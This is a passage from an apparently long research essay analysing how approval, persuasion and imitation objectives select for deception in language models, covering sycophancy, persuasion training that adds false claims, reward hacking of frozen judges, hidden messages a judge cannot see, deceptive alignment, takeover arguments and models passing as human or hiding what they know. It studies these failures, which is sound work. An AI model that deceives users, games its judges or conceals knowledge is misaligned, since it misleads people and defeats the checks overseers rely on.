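The general preference for agreement is weak. The two responses often agreed with the user equally, and some of the larger differences in agreement occurred where the user was right. This is good evidence against the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they always prefer flattery.

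Chatbot Arena users favoured agreement most strongly when they were wrong on moral or personal matters, and more when the stakes were high than when they were low. Crowdworkers playing a user favoured it more when the stakes were low. This difference fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who hold a belief themselves are more likely to reward agreement with it. It doesn't prove the conjecture, because the prompts differed between collections and the two answers in Chatbot Arena usually came from different models, so the more agreeable answer may have won for some other reason.

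Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that rewarding agreement with valid claims might also teach a reward model to favour agreement in general. Hahm and colleagues found a similar effect with the word "AI", which their reward model learned to favour because the word had accompanied good answers.

Shapira and colleagues derive a condition that limits how much training increases sycophancy. The change in sycophancy on a prompt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting model's chance of agreeing with the false belief. This product is 0.25 if the model agrees half the time, but about 0.01 if it agrees only 1% of the time. With the same difference in reward, weak optimisation would change the first model's behaviour about 25 times as much. Sycophancy should therefore grow fastest on questions where the starting model agrees about half the time.

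Some sycophancy arises without user ratings. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, without further training. They also trained a small Llama model with automated judges whose grading criteria emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising values they had chosen because they tend to favour sycophancy produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

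### Competing for sales, votes and likes

A seller or a campaign has a more direct reason to optimise for approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The judge in training was another model, GPT-4o-mini, which played 20 audience members. Each had its own biography, read two messages and picked one.

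The simpler of the two methods trained the model to imitate whichever message the majority preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. A second OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then compared each message with its source to detect false claims. The table shows the results of text feedback, with gains in percentage points above an even split in head-to-head contests with the untrained model.

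| Task and model | Gain | False or misleading before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The abstract reports relative increases, which look more dramatic. It pairs 14.0% more deceptive marketing with a 6.3% gain in sales, and 22.3% more disinformation with a 4.9% gain in votes, but the two figures in each pair come from different training runs. The 14.0% rise is also only about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is much firmer, because it represents about 49 false posts instead of 17 and comes from the same run as the 7.5% gain in engagement.

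Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so gaining popularity did not require more of it. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average, but disinformation in elections did not rise on average.

People took part only in a check after training, in which they compared pairs of product descriptions. They preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. The training therefore made the descriptions more appealing to people, but the check does not show that the false details caused this.

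Some of the falsehoods probably helped to sell. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. A customer who wants silicone cannot tell from the pitch that the claim is invented. Other falsehoods look like by-products. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78, and it is hard to see why anyone would prefer the wrong number. Perhaps the audience liked specific details, and the model sometimes got them wrong. El and Zou could have tested this by correcting only the false details and asking the audience to choose again, but they did not.

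### Political persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, came closer to such a test, with real people as judges. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers used AI systems, checked against professional fact-checkers, to assess 466,769 claims that the models made.

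Telling a model to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a basic instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The successful method was best-of-n selection using a reward model, which had learned from about 56,000 conversations to predict changes in listeners' beliefs. At every turn, the system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

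Accuracy usually fell when persuasion rose. When asked to use information, the newest version of GPT-4o in the study made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The table shows the effects of four other changes, in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
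| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a large Llama model to fabricate information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

Under the most persuasive combination of conditions, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. On average, models made 5.6 claims, and 16.0% were inaccurate. A listener would have heard between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also more than three times as many accurate ones.

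The evidence suggests that persuasion came from the number of claims and that the falsehoods were a by-product. Instructing the model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. Across all conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. In Sober's terms, this would be selection of falsehood but selection for quantity. However, the instruction to fabricate made only another 2.5% of claims inaccurate, so that test could not have detected a modest benefit from each falsehood.

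A follow-up with newer models and 6,923 people supports the same explanation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. When an AI was forced to write short messages at human speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than coached debaters. The restriction also changed message length and speed, so the result does not isolate the effect of making fewer claims.

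Listeners were hardly more likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up when more of the persuader's claims were false (correlation 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Training against judges like these neither rewards nor penalises falsehood itself. It favours whatever lets the model make more claims, including making them up when it runs out of relevant facts.

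The shift in opinion produced by AI was still present after a median of ten months, but it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give more real money to charity than professional canvassers did, but Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect on new donations about four and a half months later.

People may resist falsehood better when the question has a right answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for the true answer and 71% when arguing for the false one. Human persuaders succeeded 59% and 34% of the time. Debate also relies on truth having an advantage to help its judge. But when models argued, truth's advantage was clear only in the first trials, at 82% against 60%. In the final trials the rates were 81% and 78%, a difference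 that could be chance. Rewarding persuasion would favour true answers if the model could choose its side and truth kept its early advantage, but a model assigned the false side would be rewarded only for defending it better.

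## Why imitating people differs from pleasing them

Voters and customers reward a message for its effect on them, whereas an imitation objective rewards an output for resembling what people produce, regardless of its effect. This difference changes how much deception training favours and what kind.

### What the best possible judge can detect

Suppose a judge receives one output, equally likely to come from a person or from the model, and has to guess which. Let p(x) be the probability that a person produces output x, and q(x) the probability that the model does. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Are GANs overkill for NLP?*, define the judge's advantage as the share of model outputs that the judge calls machine-made, minus the share of human outputs that the judge calls machine-made. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0 and perfect judgement gives 1. In general,

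accuracy = 1/2 + advantage/2

The best possible judge calls an output machine-made whenever the model is more likely than a person to produce it. That judge's advantage equals the total variation distance between the two distributions:

TV = the sum, over all outputs x, of max(0, q(x) − p(x))

The distance is zero only when the distributions match exactly. Imitation training is meant to reduce this distance, or a similar one, to zero.

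Suppose a model answers buyers' questions for people selling used cars. Every car has been in an accident, and every buyer asks about it. Human sellers deny the accident 20% of the time and admit it otherwise.

| How often the model denies the accident | Answer that the best judge calls machine-made | Judge's advantage | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | admission | 0.20 | 60% |
| 5% | admission | 0.15 | 57.5% |
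| 20% | neither is a clue | 0 | 50% |
| 100% | denial | 0.80 | 90% |

A perfectly honest model is easier to tell apart from a person than one that lies as often as people do, so imitation training aims for the human denial rate of 20%, whether or not buyers can check what they're told. With an approval objective, strong training on buyers' ratings would push denials towards 100% if buyers couldn't check and liked to hear that the car was sound, but towards zero if they could check.

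### Next-word prediction as imitation

Language models usually first learn to predict the next word of existing text, without a judge. This training also minimises a KL divergence, but one that averages log(p(x)/q(x)) over human outputs instead of the model's own.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that predicting human text is closely related to fooling a judge who tries to tell it from machine text. If a judge has an advantage of a, one can correct the model by multiplying the probability of every output the judge calls machine-made by exp(−a), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. This lowers the model's average log loss on human text (the penalty for giving low probability to the real text) by at least a²/2. In the car example, a judge who calls admissions machine-made has an advantage of 0.15 against the model that denies 5% of the time. One correction raises its denials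 from 5% to 5.8%, and further corrections move it closer to the human rate of 20%. So as the model gets better at predicting human sellers, it lies more, until its rate matches theirs.

When a model is too simple, the version that best predicts people can differ from the version that best fools a judge. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues describe a model of people's ages that must give equal probability to every age from zero up to some maximum. The best predictor has to set the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest person alive at the time, to avoid ruling that person out. About one in six of the ages it generates are then at least 100, which any judge would notice. A lower maximum would fool judges better but would give some real people's ages zero probability.

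Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a stronger result for recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Their procedure trains a network, and then a slightly larger one, to the lowest loss possible for its size. If the larger network's loss is hardly lower, no judge below a certain size can tell the smaller network's text from the training text by examining k tokens in a row. If such a judge existed, building it into the larger network would have lowered that network's loss further.

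The judge in this theorem can be any test of a fixed property, including factual correctness. For example, if a small network could check a passage for false arithmetic, the model's rate of false arithmetic would have to be close to the rate in its training text.

The theorem assumes that training finds the best network of each size, which real training does not guarantee. It also allows the model's running time to grow exponentially with the length of the stretch. Cao and Vempala show why running time matters with an example in which a person writes a true sentence about the prime factors of a huge number by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that has to continue the sentence after the number would need to factor it, which researchers often assume is intractable, while a judge only has to multiply the factors to catch a mistake. Real models therefore fall short of perfect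 imitation even where their output is easy to check.

### Judges that keep learning and judges that stop

In adversarial training, the judge is a discriminator network. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the ideal score for a judge of this kind. Apart from a number that depends only on the prompt, it is

score(x) = log(p(x)/q(x))

An output's score is positive if people produce it more often than the model does, and negative if the model produces it more often. When the two distributions match, every output gets the same score, so the model can't raise its score by changing its outputs. This works only if the judge is kept up to date, because the model's distribution changes as it learns.

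Suppose a judge learns to distinguish people, who deny accidents 20% of the time, from a model that denies them 5% of the time, and the developers then freeze the judge. Denials score log(0.20/0.05), about 1.4, and admissions score about −0.2. A model that maximised this score would deny every accident. The frozen judge would rate it as very human, but a judge that had seen its recent answers could identify it with 90% accuracy. Maximising a frozen judge's "human" score is therefore an approval objective, even though the judge is asked whether a person wrote the answer, not whether the answer is good.

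A penalty for moving away from the starting policy limits the overshoot. Under the exponential reweighting formula, training against the frozen judge would raise denials from 5% to exactly 20% if β were 1, 54% if β were 0.5, and over 99% if β were 0.1. The developers could not work out which β to use from the judge's scores.

A judge that keeps learning corrects such errors. Once denials reach 54%, an updated judge gives them a negative score and training pushes them back down. But denials settle only if the model moves in small enough steps. Suppose it fully optimises against each new judge before the next update, with a penalty only for leaving its latest policy. With β = 0.5, denials swing between 5% and 54% forever. With β = 2, they rise steadily to 10%, 14% and 17%, then settle at 20%. Paul Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a judge with a longer memory. At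 each step, it has to distinguish the human from every strategy the imitator has found so far, so returning to an old strategy would not help.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) trained small open models to imitate the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, using either a frozen judge or one that kept learning. The model began to exploit the frozen judge after about 300 training steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled GPT-5-Chat's. Training remained stable for thousands of steps when the judge kept learning.

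This is only one comparison, its target was a model rather than people, and excessive length is an easy failure to notice. A judge that learns also doesn't guarantee that the imitator will reproduce everything the target does. In a toy experiment with a student too simple to match its teacher, Ye and colleagues found that adversarial training concentrated the student's outputs on the part of the teacher's range it could reach, while ordinary copying spread them over the whole range. An imitator trained adversarially could therefore match people's usual behaviour but lose some of their variety.

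### The argument that imitation is a safe target

If training really does push a model towards human behaviour, it should also push it away from anything no human would do. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, use this to argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. Their argument runs as follows:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
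2. Very few humans who did so would then accept human extinction.
3. A model that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to distinguish from one.
4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.
5. So an advanced imitation learner will probably not do this.

Christiano made a similar point in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. A judge intelligent enough to recognise catastrophic consequences could use them as a sign that the machine had acted, so training an imitator to pass as human would discourage it from causing them.

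The fourth premise depends on what counts as imitating well. Suppose a model behaves exactly like a person 99% of the time and does something no person would do the other 1%. Even the best judge has an advantage of only 0.01, and the average log loss for a whole output is only about 0.01 higher than a perfect imitator's, so the model scores very well on average despite its occasional inhuman behavior. Seizing control would presumably take a long series of successful actions, which makes it less likely to result from a rare slip. But the argument still depends on the model imitating people accurately in unusual situations, not just on a small average error.

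The argument also rules out much less when the concern is deception, because people lie all the time, whereas they have never taken over the world. Lying about a car's history would not distinguish a model from a person, so good imitation could at most ensure that the model didn't do it much more often than people do.

Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term much more dangerous, because those agents are trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. A chatbot that first learns from human text and then trains on human ratings has had both kinds of training, and their argument covers only the first.

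### Imitators that fall short

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the AI researcher David Krueger argued that an almost correct imitation of people could be dangerous. People plan, so a flexible model that learns to imitate their decisions should learn something close to their planning process, but probably not exactly the same one. For example, a person might plan only a limited distance ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the model might learn to plan without that limit. It could then pursue power as a means to its goals, even though nobody it imitated had done so.

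Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner smart enough to take over the world should be smart enough to notice that people don't plan this way. Even thorough human work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, looks nothing like seizing all available resources to ensure the paper succeeds. A learner also has to explain all its data, and a theory that people act like people in most situations but plan without limit in a few special ones would be needlessly complicated. If a small change to the model would explain the data better, training should make that change.

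This reply is convincing for a learner that has finished learning. But a network partway through training might learn that people make plans before it learns how modest those plans are, and using it at that point could be dangerous. In the comments on his post, Krueger said he did not expect imitation good enough to fool an ideal judge any time soon, and that he was concerned about the systems people might actually build. He was also unsure how serious the problem was. He acknowledged in the post that small mistakes in the imitation may be relatively harmless, and that developers could restrict the model so that it cannot learn to plan.

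In *Against mimicry*, Christiano described a failure that involves no planning. A person shows a robot how to stack blocks, succeeding in three seconds 95% of the time and knocking the pile over the other 5%. The robot can knock the pile over just as a person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack the blocks. Since people never stack that slowly, the robot resembles them most by knocking the pile over every time.

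The total variation distance doesn't quite support this conclusion, because the best judge would identify the robot with 97.5% accuracy whether it always failed or succeeded slowly half the time. But the log-ratio score of an ideal learning judge does favour failure. It is infinitely negative for slow stacking, which people never do, and only moderately negative for knocking the blocks over.

The same thing could happen with facts. A biographer who gives someone's birthday has usually looked it up. A model that has learned the style of biographies but not this date can at best guess among the days of the year, and will nearly always be wrong. Writing that the date is unknown would be more honest, but biographers rarely do that, so prediction training would discourage it. The model would then state far more falsehoods than the people it imitates, even though no judge had rewarded a falsehood.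 As Krueger's post mentions, the underlying difficulty is that the person may have information the model lacks.

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the human always complete the task, but try to do so in a way that the judge will mistake for the machine's. A person would stack blocks slowly so that the robot could copy a successful attempt. By the same logic, a biographer could write "I don't know the date" wherever the model wouldn't know it. Christiano also considers falling back on maximising a rater's score for how well the machine reproduces the intended behaviour. That would again be an approval objective, with the problems caused by a judge's mistakes.

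### Differences the judge cannot see

An imitator can also differ from people in ways that the judge doesn't notice. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes a hypothetical imitator that produces photos of cat drawings, as people do, but hides messages in them. The judge cannot detect the messages and so cannot tell the imitator from a person. Changing a distribution is generally easier than detecting the change, because someone hiding a message needs only one way to do it, while a judge has to consider every way it might be hidden.

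An imitator won't learn to hide information unless something in its training rewards hiding. The CycleGAN network hid photographs inside the maps it generated because it was also trained to reconstruct the photographs from those maps. Pure imitation has no such second goal, so a difference the judge can't detect goes unpenalized but isn't rewarded. Next-word prediction adds further protection because any probability the model gives to hidden messages is taken away from what people really wrote, which raises its loss whether or not a judge could find the messages. The drawback, according to *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, is that the loss does not show how badly a model is doing in absolute terms. A judge can immediately see that a Sudoku solution is wrong, but the loss alone would not reveal that the model can't solve Sudokus.

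A hidden difference inside the model would be more worrying. A commenter on Krueger's post pointed out that the judge in a generative adversarial network receives only the imitator's outputs, not its internal states. The judge would also have to recognise dangerous behaviour that never occurred in training, including subtle ways of taking control. Another commenter described Christiano's approach as having an overseer look inside the imitator during training and push it away from anything malign.

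In the deceptive alignment scenario, an imitator with a hidden goal would copy people perfectly during training and stop afterwards. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely for two reasons. First, a part of the network that pursued a goal would exist only because it helped the network predict accurately, so it would not need to model a world that lasted beyond the next training update. Second, its only useful job during training would be to approve the human-like answer that another part had computed, which takes essentially no computation. They expect training to reuse its parameters for something more useful, which would gradually destroy the hidden goal.

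They admit that the argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on how the network is built. But it does identify a real difference. Training for approval can reward skill at influencing the judge, while an imitator gains nothing from being more persuasive than the people it copies.

### What a perfect imitation would contain

A perfect imitator would lie as often as people do in the same situation. It would lie more when continuing a swindler's letter than when continuing a laboratory report, because swindlers lie more than people who write laboratory reports. Its lies would be no more convincing than human lies. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's data believed about 53% of human lies, and they should believe exact copies of those lies equally often. Cohen and Hutter apply similar reasoning to a model that imitates someone writing a story about a superintelligence. The writer doesn't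 know how to take over the real world, so the model's story won't contain a working plan for doing so.

However, a sentence that is true when a person writes it about themselves can be false when a machine produces it.

| Question | Usual human answer | The same answer from a machine |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | true |
| Has this car been in an accident? | true or false, depending on the seller | true or false equally often |
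| Are you a person? | yes | false |
| What did you do at the weekend? | an account that is usually true | false |

Perfect imitation produces falsehoods at the human rate on the first two questions, but on the last two it produces them nearly every time, even if the people it imitates are completely honest. A model that answered those last two truthfully would be easy to identify. If 99% of people say they are a person and the model always says it is not, the best judge has an advantage of 0.99 on that question.

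In adversarial training with a human target, the machine earns its reward by giving the judge a false belief about who acted. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano describes a game in which the machine gains one point if the judge guesses wrongly who acted and loses one if the judge guesses correctly. Telling the judge who acted would remove the reward. In Sober's terms, this is selection for deception about identity. The same is true of training with Turing-test rewards, in which the judge's guess determines the model's score.

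An imitator's lies about other subjects do not earn reward by fooling the judge. A judge who knows the car was in an accident will still consider a denial human, because human sellers sometimes deny accidents. Once the model denies accidents at the human rate of 20%, replacing a denial with an admission does not change its score. So telling the judge about the accident would not stop an imitator from lying, although it would remove the reward for lying under an approval objective.

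Next-word prediction is a less clear case of selection for deception, because it involves no judge who could form a false belief during training. The model learns to write about its weekend because people wrote such sentences, and the deception begins only when a reader thinks a person wrote the model's words. The text can be just as misleading, but training did not reward the model for causing the reader's mistake.

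Developers can prevent many of these false self-descriptions by choosing different text to imitate. If people write example answers from the point of view of an AI system, a model that matches them will say that it is an AI system. The examples still have to be true of the model in other respects. A programmer who ends an example answer with "I ran the tests and they passed" has probably run them. A model that learns to write that sentence without learning to run the tests will make a false claim, even though the person it learned from was honest.

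## Experiments in passing as human

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. Each tries to convince the judge that it is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this game with language models and found that judges often picked the machine as the person. The first results appeared in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025).

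### One judge and two witnesses

Each judge chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen, knowing that exactly one was human. After five minutes, the judge had to pick the human. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length so that judges could not identify it by instant answers. The participants, 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, took turns as judges and human witnesses in 1,023 games. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

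| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without one | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges would pick a perfect imitation as the human half the time, but they would do the same for any machine if they were guessing. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check for guessing. Judges picked the person over ELIZA about three times in four, so they were not simply guessing.

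Every language model received a prompt saying that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. GPT-4.5's win rate halved without that description. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

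Jones and Bergen chose this persona after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, so they selected to some extent for passing as human, but they did this by choosing among prompts and models, not by changing a model's parameters. Nobody had trained GPT-4.5 or Llama to win Turing tests. The models claimed to be human because their instructions told them to, so the experiment shows that they were able to pass as human, not that training had selected for this ability. The ability still matters because reinforcement learning can easily make a behaviour more common when the model already produces it sometimes.

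Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute conversations and 205 Prolific workers. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Llama had won 65% against Prolific workers in the five-minute test. The extra time may have helped judges a little, but the difference could also be due to chance.

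### What judges looked for

Judges mostly made small talk. They asked about daily life or personal details in 61% of games and about opinions, feelings or experiences in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful for telling humans from models. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily answer questions about human experiences because people have written so much about them.

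Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried to override the model's instructions. Few did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Knowing about language models or frequently using chatbots made no consistent difference to their accuracy.

When judges explained their choices, they most often mentioned writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%). They were more often right when they cited how directly a witness handled questions, or something the witness did not know. One judge picked a witness who "didn't know something that any AI should know". A model that knows the answer may therefore have to pretend not to in order to pass. Some judges took ELIZA for a person because they did not expect an AI system to be rude or sarcastic.

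### How a machine can seem more human than people

Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, which makes it a worse imitation of people than if they had chosen it in 50%. Reversing the judges' choices would have identified the real person in 73% of games, so the conversations differed in some way that these judges noticed but misinterpreted, and that a better judge could use.

Jones and Bergen explain that a judge compares each witness with an idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit the judge's idea of a person better than a real person does. They add that people also differ in how well they fit it, so if two people competed as witnesses, one might regularly win. The human witnesses had no persona to play, and they might have matched GPT-4.5 if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

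So a model can win more games by fitting judges' expectations than by matching the way people talk. If developers trained a model on verdicts from judges like these, its reward would keep rising after it became as convincing as a person, as happens with a frozen judge.

### Training with a Turing-test reward

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model in this way and had to deal with that problem. They wanted to simulate particular users, for purposes such as testing chatbots and studying behaviour. Their method, Turing-RL, works as follows:

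1. The model, Qwen3-8B, reads some of a user's earlier messages, a short description of the user that another model has written, and the conversation so far.
2. It reasons about what the user might say and writes four possible replies.
3. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, compares each reply with the one the user really wrote. It gives a score s from 1, meaning that the real reply is much more likely to be the user's, to 7, meaning that the model's reply is.
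4. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

The model had already learned to copy real replies before this training began. The reward for each reply is

reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 1 earns no reward, a score of 4 (no preference) earns 0.5, and the reward is capped at about 0.67 for scores of 5, 6 and 7. In preliminary experiments without this cap, the judge began to score the model's replies as substantially more human than the real ones. Wang and colleagues treated this as reward hacking, meaning that the model had found a way to raise its score without doing what they wanted.

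The cap limits the problem, but perfect imitation is still not the best strategy. If the model's replies had exactly the same distribution as the user's, the judge would favour each side equally often and the average score would be 4. The average reward would then be at most 0.5, and lower if the judge often gave extreme scores, because the cap reduces the reward for a 7 but does not raise the reward for a 1. A model that always scored 5 would earn 0.67. Training therefore still favours replies that look slightly more like the user's than the user's own replies do.

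*Echo-N1* (2025) describes using leading general-purpose models to reward a model in training for sounding human. The judges could not reliably tell human sentences from machine ones, and the model severely exploited their mistakes. The researchers collected the outputs that fooled the judges as difficult test cases and concluded that they needed to train their own judge.

### The test with 360 people

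Wang and colleagues then recruited 360 people from Prolific to check the results. Each participant read some of a user's earlier messages and two replies, and chose the reply they thought the user had written. The table shows how often people chose the model's reply over the real one. Each figure is based on 600 judgements and has a margin of error of five or six percentage points.

| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit discussions |
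|---|---|---|
| Copying real replies only | 49% | 41% |
| Copying, then a reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Copying, then the Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

On Reddit, people could tell that something was wrong with replies from the model trained only by copying. The Turing reward removed most of that difference, but so did the reward for similar content, for which a judge checked only whether the reply made the same points as the real one. In chatbot conversations, people already could not tell the copying model's replies from the user's. With the Turing reward, people chose the model's replies somewhat more often than the real ones, despite the cap.

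People may have missed a real difference on Reddit. Reddit discussions were harder to judge, and Wang and colleagues advise treating the human results as a check on broad trends. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they used as a separate judge, usually identified the real reply at least as often as a majority vote of about six people did.

Sonnet also rated the trained model's chatbot messages as more specific to the conversation and the user than real users' messages. In one example, the real user changed the subject, while every model stayed on it. A model that never changes the subject differs from people, but a judge who expects a sensible reply may count this in its favour.

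Wang and colleagues acknowledge that model judges have their own blind spots. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports on a study in which seven chatbots tried to tell people from AI systems and identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. Sonnet may have done better because it had the user's earlier messages and a real reply for comparison.

Like other training with Turing-test rewards, Turing-RL selected for deception about authorship. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could use such a model to impersonate real people, and they recommend watermarks and better detectors. They did not measure whether the replies were true, so their experiment does not show whether learning to pass as a person made the model less honest about anything else.

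### When fooling the judge made answers more accurate

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (October 2026) did measure correctness, but in a model trained to imitate another model rather than a person. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to pass as the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Flash. Qwen answered a question, and DeepSeek estimated the probability that the answer was its own. The reward was the logarithm of that probability. Qwen never saw a correct answer or one of DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek was never asked whether an answer was right.

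The small model became better at fooling DeepSeek in all four subjects and answered new questions more accurately. The table gives averages over three training runs. The last column shows results from training with a program that checked each answer.

| Subject | Accuracy before | After the fooling reward | Gain in points | After a correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 57.9% | 70.3% | 12.4 | 69.0% |
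| School mathematics | 55.7% | 68.8% | 13.0 | 71.9% |
| Programming | 38.8% | 44.3% | 5.4 | 47.0% |
| Database queries | 47.9% | 59.8% | 11.9 | 59.0% |

The small model's accuracy rose because DeepSeek's guesses about authorship correlated with whether the answer was correct. DeepSeek answered 96.3% of the mathematics questions correctly, compared with 55.7% for the small model before training. A judge who looked only at whether the answer was correct could therefore have told the two apart about 70% of the time. To remove that clue, the small model had to get more answers right.

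The researchers tested whether correctness itself affected the reward, much as one could test a rater by correcting the false sentences in an answer. They took 100 correct answers in each subject and made each one wrong with a small change, such as replacing the final number or reversing a comparison in a program. This typically cut DeepSeek's probability of claiming the answer by a factor of about 3.5 for common-sense questions and about 70 for database queries. Adding an irrelevant opening line changed the probability by a factor of only about two. In Sober's terms, training selected for correctness and not merely for a style that accompanied it.

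This result shows that rewarding a system for fooling a judge does not always select for deception in what the system says. The system was rewarded only when the judge was wrong about who had written the answer, and the easiest way to cause that mistake was to answer correctly.

The fooling reward had an advantage over the correctness reward. The training algorithm compares four answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones, so it learns nothing when all four get the same score. With the correctness reward, this happened for 74–93% of questions, depending on the subject. DeepSeek's probabilities almost always differed, and they carried some information about which wrong answer was closer to right. When two programs both failed, the one that passed more tests got the higher reward about 62% of the time.

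### Why the result may not extend to human judges

DeepSeek was 26 to 41 percentage points more accurate than the small model in every subject, and a program could check the answer to every question. Human raters often judge answers that they could not have produced and cannot quickly check. The reward model in the study by Wen and colleagues had a similar limitation, because it scored arguments about a passage without access to the passage.

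The edited answers were also easier to reject than a good deception would be. In the common-sense and mathematics questions, the researchers changed only the final answer, so DeepSeek may have been detecting the contradiction between that answer and the reasoning above it. An answer with consistent but wrong reasoning would be a harder test. Even in this study, between 3% and 18% of the tenth of answers that DeepSeek was most inclined to claim were wrong, depending on the subject. The study does not report whether the errors remaining after training were more convincing than earlier ones, so the composition claim could hold here even though accuracy rose.

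The researchers repeated the training with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the judge, asking it ten times whether it had written each answer. Accuracy rose by 13.3 points on common-sense questions, 6.9 in programming and 15.6 on database queries, but fell by 22.7 points in mathematics. Meanwhile, the share of mathematics answers that GPT-5 Mini identified as its own rose from 85% to 88%. The small model being trained had started writing its final answers in a mathematical notation that the grading program did not accept, so its arithmetic may not have become worse. The researchers ran this version only once per subject. The result shows that a judge can keep accepting answers while measured accuracy falls sharply, especially when it accepts most answers from the start and its verdicts therefore provide little to learn from.

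The effect of training a model to imitate depends on the target as well as the judge. A model imitating people may have to get more answers wrong, whereas one imitating a stronger model has to get more right. Suppose that 20% of people know the answer to some question and a model knows it 95% of the time. To match people on that question, the model has to answer wrongly or say it doesn't know 80% of the time, usually when it does know. The judges in Jones and Bergen's test treated lack of knowledge as a sign that they were talking to a human, and it was one of their more reliable signs. The same kind of reward could therefore teach a weak model to be accurate and a strong one to hide what it knows.

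### Honesty after training to seem human

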